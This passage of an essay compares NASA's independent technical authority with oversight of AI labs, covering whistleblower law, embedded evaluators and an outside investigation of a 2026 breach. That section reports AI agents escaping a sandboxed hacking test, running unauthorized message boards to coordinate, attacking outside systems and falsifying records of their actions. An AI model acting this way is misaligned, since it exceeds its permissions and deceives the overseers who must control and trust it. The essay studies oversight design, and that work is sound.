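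The result was the Independent Technical Authority, a network of people rather than a department. The administrator delegated authority to the chief engineer, who passed it on to experts called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. They could set technical requirements and approve or refuse departures from them. Headquarters paid for this work from a common pool. On matters of human safety, a warrant holder had the same standing as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disputes between them.

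The chief engineer also gained a say in shuttle launches without depending on the programme for money or promotion. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes Rex Geveden, who held the post, as providing the opposing argument that had been missing from deliberations over Columbia.

### How the authority itself could fail

In 2005 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues analysed the new authority as they would hazardous machinery. Leveson had argued in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that accidents often come from a gradual loss of control, in which an organization drifts into a dangerous state through small adaptations without anyone deciding to take the risk.

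The group began with the hazard it wanted to prevent, which was poor engineering and management decisions leading to an accident. It then mapped who could constrain whom, and what information each of them received in return, from Congress down to the contractors. For every responsibility on the map, it asked how the person holding it might fail. This produced a list of about 250 risks. In *Engineering a Safer World*, her later book on system safety, Leveson sorts the ways the authority could fail into four kinds:

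- It approves something unsafe.
- It forbids something safe, and so loses support.
- It takes so long to decide that the decision has little effect.
- It decides well, but the engineers and operators do not act on the decision.

Excessive caution and delay count as dangers here because NASA's leaders could weaken an authority that held up missions without good reason.

*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, by Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, describes how a safety authority can gain or lose credibility and support after it is set up. System dynamics simulates quantities that build up or decline over time, such as open waivers or staff experience, and the feedback between them. For example, respected engineers make an authority credible, and a credible authority attracts respected engineers. If those engineers leave, the authority can lose credibility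 and struggle to replace them. Success can also undermine support, because after years without an accident the problem looks solved.

The group ran its model 200 times with slightly different assumptions about the authority. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk under control for a long time. In the rest, it became effective quickly and then collapsed, and risk rose steeply. The number of open waivers was a poor warning sign because waivers piled up only after risk had begun to rise. A growing backlog of incidents under investigation was an earlier sign.

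These proportions depend on the equations and the range of assumptions the group chose, so they do not mean that NASA had a one in four chance of failure. The more useful result is that the same design can succeed or collapse depending on whether it has continued support and good staff, which a rule about waivers cannot guarantee.

### Why NASA changed it

NASA did not keep the warrant holders long enough to test the model. Michael Griffin became administrator in April 2005. In July, Discovery made the first shuttle flight since the Columbia accident, and a large piece of foam came off its tank but missed the craft. After that flight, Griffin and the chief engineer began to replace the warrant holders with a technical authority process inside the existing engineering departments at NASA's field centres.

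Outside reviewers were divided about what NASA had achieved by then. The Return to Flight Task Group, which assessed NASA's response to the Board, concluded that the Independent Technical Authority met the intent of the recommendation, according to a report on SpaceRef. Seven of its members, including William Wegner, a former deputy head of Naval Reactors, were less satisfied. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) warned in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that judging the recommendations one at a time might exaggerate NASA's progress.

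Griffin explained the change in emails to NASA's executives in 2006. He wrote that programme managers needed the authority to manage their programmes' risks within limits that others set. Some people in the engineering departments wrongly believed that they owned "all requirements", including those for what a mission should achieve. NASA also wanted the departments with the expertise to hold the authority, to make clear who was responsible. To rebuild that expertise, it planned a corps of senior technical fellows, who would advise but hold no technical authority.

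Under Griffin's scheme, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe flight, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and safety staff certify that the manager has complied. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* add that people with technical authority get their funding from outside the programme, and that disagreements move up one level at a time, to the administrator if necessary. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* page describes much the same chain today, with separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

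This version kept engineers outside the programme manager's chain of command but close to the work, so they could see problems that a warrant holder elsewhere might never hear about. Its weakness is that the engineers' authority passes through the centre directors, who have their own reasons to want a programme to succeed, since programmes bring work to their centres. In 1986 the presidential commission criticized Marshall's management for trying to contain the booster problems internally.

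The shuttle's later record is too short to show which version was better. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. It had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had a 68% chance of completing 22 safely without any reform.

### Starliner

In June 2024 NASA launched two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built under contract. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule's movement. The crew and ground controllers recovered four thrusters, and the capsule docked. After months of argument, NASA brought it back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

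In February 2026, when technical authority was about twenty years old, NASA's investigators published a report describing, in several respects, the situation the Board had wanted to prevent. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their qualified limits. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, which the investigators called "effectively mischaracterizing the severity" of the danger. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had faced the same reversal before both shuttle accidents.

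The programme also kept control over what counted as a serious event. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to staff, NASA's administrator writes that the agency did not declare a mishap although the cost was a hundred times the threshold for its most serious category (Isaacman, 2026). Concern for Starliner's reputation influenced that decision, and the programme at first investigated itself. This is why the Board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly.

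The investigation also found that NASA had bought Starliner as something close to a service, with little insight into how Boeing developed it, so NASA's engineers could not examine data the agency had never asked for. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) reports overlapping decision authority, selective data sharing and leaders who seemed dismissive of dissent. It also reports that the propulsion system had lacked a required level of backup for the return to Earth since early in development, and that nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch.

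The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, reached similar conclusions in its 2025 annual report. The panel called the failure to declare a mishap "a diffusion of safety accountability", as quoted in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. It recommended that NASA rewrite its rules to require a timely declaration, and that it stop using contracts that limit its view of unproven spacecraft. NASA's own summary lists technical authority among the connected factors behind the agency's biggest challenges. The panel's chair, Susan Helms, was one of the seven members of the 2005 task group who thought NASA's progress looked better than it was.

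The panel also warned about staffing, and expected NASA's workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960. An authority that loses its experienced engineers can still refuse a waiver, but it may no longer have the expertise to judge when it should.

This doesn't prove that technical authority failed. The investigation's three root causes were NASA's hands-off approach, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and a wish to have two successful providers, which led NASA to accept more risk. The technical authority process itself was not among them. The people who doubted Starliner also got their way on the most important decision, which was to bring the capsule back without its crew. They were right, because another thruster failed during the descent and left one axis of control without a backup. But people the investigators interviewed described shouting and distrust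 in the meetings, far from the orderly escalation that NASA's rules provide for.

### Who would hold these powers at an AI lab

Applying the Board's criteria to an AI lab means asking who is responsible for the safety thresholds, who may waive them, who sees the raw results, and who controls the safety budget.

At OpenAI, company leadership is responsible for both the thresholds and the exceptions to them. The April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions that include publicly acknowledging the change. But the leaders who would grant the exception would also feel the competitive pressure. Under the Board's scheme, a separate body would have to agree to the exception.

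OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs come closer because they let the head of safety stop a run. They resemble a 2002 proposal to give a NASA safety office one of three "keys" to a launch, which the Board thought useful but imperfect. A veto works only if its holder knows enough to use it. If research staff had instead needed a waiver to run the ExploitGym hacking test with some safeguards switched off, they would have had to describe the sandbox and the monitoring to someone outside their team in June, and account for the earlier security alerts before restarting the test in July.

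With direct access to raw results, the authority could open any log or transcript and search every anomaly report, including closed ones. The Safety Advisory Group could ask for the originals of the reports it receives, but a group that reads only conclusions has little reason to ask for them.

An AI lab's safety budget consists largely of computing power. A safety team that cannot run its own tests depends on the developers' results, much as NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme's analyses. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike. When he resigned, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". An authority in the Board's sense would get a fixed allocation of computing power that research managers could not reduce when they were short of capacity.

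The submarine analogy is weakest on the requirements. The Navy can specify how much pressure a pipe joint must withstand and test whether it does. Nobody can yet specify as precisely when a model has become too dangerous to train or release. The owner of an AI threshold would therefore be making contestable judgements, and developers could more easily dismiss a refusal as excessive caution. This vagueness strengthens the case for independence, because a vague threshold is easier to loosen under pressure, but it also makes the authority more likely to lose support in the way Leveson's group feared.

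### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. According to OpenAI, its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

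The two accounts differ on whether a team still exists, but they describe largely the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

A reorganization earlier in July matters more for independence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems. If these reporting lines were still in place in August, the risk leaders reported through Jain to an executive who was also responsible for research. That arrangement would not be independent by the Board's standard, whether or not OpenAI still had a team called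 Preparedness.

The best argument for a central team is that it sees the results from every risk area, so it can combine weak ones and apply one standard across areas. Outsiders also know whom to ask afterwards why a warning went unheeded. At OpenAI, Jain could do part of this job if the leaders sent her their weak results as well as their conclusions.

But a central team can end up just collecting other people's warnings. NASA's headquarters safety office, for example, was far from the engineers who first noticed problems. Chen argues for integrating safety staff to give them an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. An embedded specialist can read the logs on the day something strange happens and ask the engineer at the next desk about it. By the time a central team gets a report, the developers may have done months of work that depends on the model.

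Embedded staff have this access, but they lose their independence if the product team also decides their promotions. They come to share the team's deadlines and its view of what is normal. The safety staff at the Columbia meetings were in much the same position.

OpenAI slowed the development of its next model in August after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached the company's critical threshold. The new arrangement did not prevent the company from acting on a serious result. But The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so the slowdown is weak evidence that the risk leaders can overrule the research organization. A result just below the threshold would be a harder test of their authority, because the rules would not require the company to act.

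A lab can combine these designs. Naval Reactors places representatives in shipyards and laboratories, where they see the work every day, but they report to its headquarters, not to the site's managers. An AI lab could likewise put its risk specialists inside research teams while someone outside research sets their pay, receives their reports and has sole authority to grant waivers. That person would also need time to learn the job and make unpopular decisions. Naval Reactors gives its director at least eight years, while Scandinaro had about five months.

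The hardest part would be making decisions quickly enough. The Navy can keep a submarine in port while engineers argue about a valve. A lab that starts new training runs every week would need enough staff in its authority to answer a constant stream of requests within hours or days. Otherwise research managers would soon have good reason to complain about delays, and the authority would be vulnerable to the kind of reorganization that ended NASA's warrant holder system.

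## Reporting routes outside the chain of command

A safety authority inside a lab still answers to the chief executive, who can reorganize it, as NASA's leaders did with the warrant holders. Warnings can also be reported through routes that executives do not fully control. Employees can go to the board, a regulator or the press, outside evaluators working in the lab can publish what they find, and the law can require a company to report certain events to the government. As with the two lines of managers in the O-ring arithmetic, such a route helps most when it starts with different people from the ordinary one.

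### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described Microsoft's test in India, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologized, saying he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the provision.

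These agreements were deliberate secrecy, but they also meant that when a safety researcher left and said nothing, outsiders could not tell whether the researcher had no concerns or had signed one.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted the letter, titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to protect staff who went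 public after other routes had failed.

Platformer complained that the signatories gave few details of what had gone wrong, which was true, but their letter was about the lack of a safe way to raise such concerns. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Altman was on that committee at the time, so it was poorly suited to handling complaints about him.

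Going straight to the board could also be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that after a major security incident he sent directors a memo on the company's weak protection against espionage, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #8*). OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. It said that his concerns were not the reason and that it had told the board about the incident before he joined. If so, the directors learned little about the incident from the memo, but they did get an employee's opinion of the company's security that had not passed through his managers.

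### What California's law gives staff

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and turned part of the letter's request into law. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for disclosing information, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act.

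The act's protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and the company's responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses of wrongdoing.

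This is a better design than the summaries that reached NASA headquarters, because directors should get the report along with management's answer to it. But quarterly reporting is slow. Suppose someone on the OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board on 26 May had used the channel that day. The break-in at Hugging Face began 46 days later, so if the quarterly date fell at random, the directors would have had about an even chance (46 in 91) of seeing the report first.

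More likely, nobody would have filed a report. The act requires a belief that the company is endangering the public, and someone who attributes the messages to a badly designed task does not believe that. An anonymous channel helps people who are alarmed but afraid to speak up, but it does little to surface a fact that has not yet alarmed anyone, which is the usual situation in structural secrecy. The act's definition of a covered employee may also exclude the first person to see an anomaly, such as an engineer on a training team who is not responsible for assessing safety.

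### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not disclose the specific reasons.

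*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the accounts of three safety team members OpenAI fired. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

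In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang received the email access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. They write that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak says he followed the policies in place at the time, while OpenAI was still writing rules for an unprecedented investigation. All three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on a new OpenAI model that would be harder to monitor.

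Outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI has published no evidence, though employers often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. The three are describing their own conduct and may not know everything the company holds against them. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo that OpenAI never raised with them.

The effect on other staff depends less on who is right. The three fear that the dismissals, and how OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Their only evidence is what they have heard, but their concern is plausible. People who do not know which act broke the rules tend to avoid anything that might, as FBI agents did under the wall before 2001.

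SB 53 might not have helped Korbak even if he was right. He was probably a covered employee, but the act does not protect disclosures to METR. The letter went to more appropriate recipients, including the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. It asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A written rule would protect confidential information as well as staff, because researchers could follow it.

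### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this role. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release, and no test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many dangers also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to problems, which a tester can't learn from the model alone.

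Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September 2026 to giving such a team ongoing access, and Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The two companies then acted rather differently.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Who | Six METR staff | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
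| Access | Close to an employee's, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to a scope agreed with each team |
| Duration | Ongoing | A pilot: six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Openness about limits | METR may reveal that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended on it | Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

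Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between a company's understanding of its systems and evaluators' understanding of them. The absence of a veto drew the most attention, including in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put more weight on the redactions, and the first results suggest that these matter at least as much as the lack of a veto.

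METR published those results on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked on the question for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, without payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers.

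A reader of that assessment is in roughly the position of a NASA director reading a summary, except that METR lists what is missing. The people who wrote it saw the evidence and do not report to anyone at Anthropic. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that independence. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone inside Anthropic may have thought the same, but before METR's review the public would have had no way of finding out.

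OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception, to see how well those tests work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader pilot. Apollo's team of six will look for attempts by models to subvert their alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use, and will check whether someone reading the models' reasoning would notice these attempts.

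NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he thinks the assessors are well chosen and the investigations are valuable. The access may grow, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a first phase.

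The difference in scope matters because an anomaly is often something nobody was looking for. If Apollo Research's pilot had been running in May 2026, it would have had a fair chance of finding the message board, since its questions cover training and attempts to get round controls. Transluce's pilot would probably have missed it. An evaluator with broad access to internal tools can come across a problem by chance, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge, while one with a fixed scope depends on whoever set the scope to have included the right areas.

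### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, shows how a lab's terms can affect an outside inquiry. The three investigators visited for two days at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which brought their time on site to six days. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added one on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

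Under the agreement, the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response, the later attack on the company's infrastructure or the effectiveness of its safeguards. Nearly all the records the investigators read came from the week starting 7 July. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

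For the first two visits, OpenAI also chose the evidence, about 285 records that it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more for the last visit, some of them overlapping, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. The investigators revised their report substantially as a result. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they would have relied on OpenAI's first selection.

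Several of the nine researchers interviewed in depth mentioned that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. The earlier episodes were out of scope, so this appears only in a footnote.

Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman on 9 September about the limits on the investigation. Blumenthal (2026) cites The New York Times for the claim that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. Citing nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since found on an abandoned German website, he also asks whether OpenAI withheld anything the investigators requested. The investigators, however, describe OpenAI as forthcoming and thank it for sharing broader data when they asked. An outside investigator working under OpenAI's terms could not have answered Blumenthal's better question, which is when the Safety and Security Committee learned of the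 breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations.

The day before the investigators agreed their terms, METR published a more ambitious plan, summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acted against its users' or developers' intentions, and independent researchers would lead, or at least review, deep investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run all the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

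At OpenAI the investigators got the records and the interviews but not the model or the training data. So they could explain in detail how the agents had organized the attack, but not whether it was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced it. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests starting with a narrower one. That is a reasonable defence of the six days if a full investigation follows.

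### What labs must tell regulators

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" and requires the largest developers to report each one to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the July 2026 breach qualify? |
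|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

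KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the act did not require OpenAI to report the breach, partly because it excludes the kind of test the company was running. The exclusion is narrower than this natural reading suggests, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on assigned targets, and some agents went beyond that and falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was small in scale and showed no materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under the act, the company makes that judgement first, much as the shuttle's booster managers decided what counted as an anomaly.

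The act does cover models that a lab never releases. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office therefore gets regular information from inside the lab, but it receives a summary of an assessment rather than the underlying logs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice that sets the European Union's reporting deadlines. Under the code, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved.

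The Next Web notes that the AI Act's reporting duties apply to models on the market, and the main model in the July attack never was. However, some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, the duty arguably applied to its part in the attack. The European Commission could not fine companies for failing to report until August 2026.

The reporting deadlines would have done little to speed up disclosure, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it, well inside either limit. A wider duty to report could have revealed the earlier history. If the law had required a report whenever a model reached the internet from a sealed test, the 15 days would have started in late May, and the Office of Emergency Services could have heard by 10 June, a month before the attack. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognize that the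 law covered the event.

Governments have stronger tools after a breach. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that fifteen states told it to preserve its documents. Investigators can subpoena the original reports, but only if they already know that something happened.

### Leaks, goodwill and too much to read

Labs object to outside routes mainly because they fear leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, and attackers have targeted METR itself. But it applies far more to training methods than to accounts of what a model did, and a lab can reduce the risk by keeping evaluators on its own machines and premises, as both companies now do. It can also restrict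 copying and publication without restricting what evaluators read. SB 53 similarly exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

Evaluators' dependence on goodwill is harder to fix. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to employees of AI companies would disqualify a financial auditor. METR itself discloses those ties.

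Money is less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and takes no fees from the labs it assesses. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold also counts against Gyges's strongest claim. Still, the investigators at OpenAI knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell from the published text which sentences it changed. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because a company could not respond to an unwelcome report by withdrawing the invitation.

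An evaluator with full access and legal backing may still have too much material to read. At OpenAI, the investigators had about 1,300 records, often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each record were only 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to do the reading. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to side with the agents they were reading about.

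Regulators would also be flooded if labs had to report every anomaly. California's SB 53 avoids this by defining incidents narrowly, but its definition misses most of what matters. Regulators could compromise by inspecting a random sample of closed reports, which would take less work. If 2% of a lab's closed anomaly reports were serious, an inspector who drew 100 at random would have an 87% chance of picking at least one serious report. The inspector would need the right to see closed reports, which SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services, and the skill to recognize a serious report that the lab's own staff had set aside.
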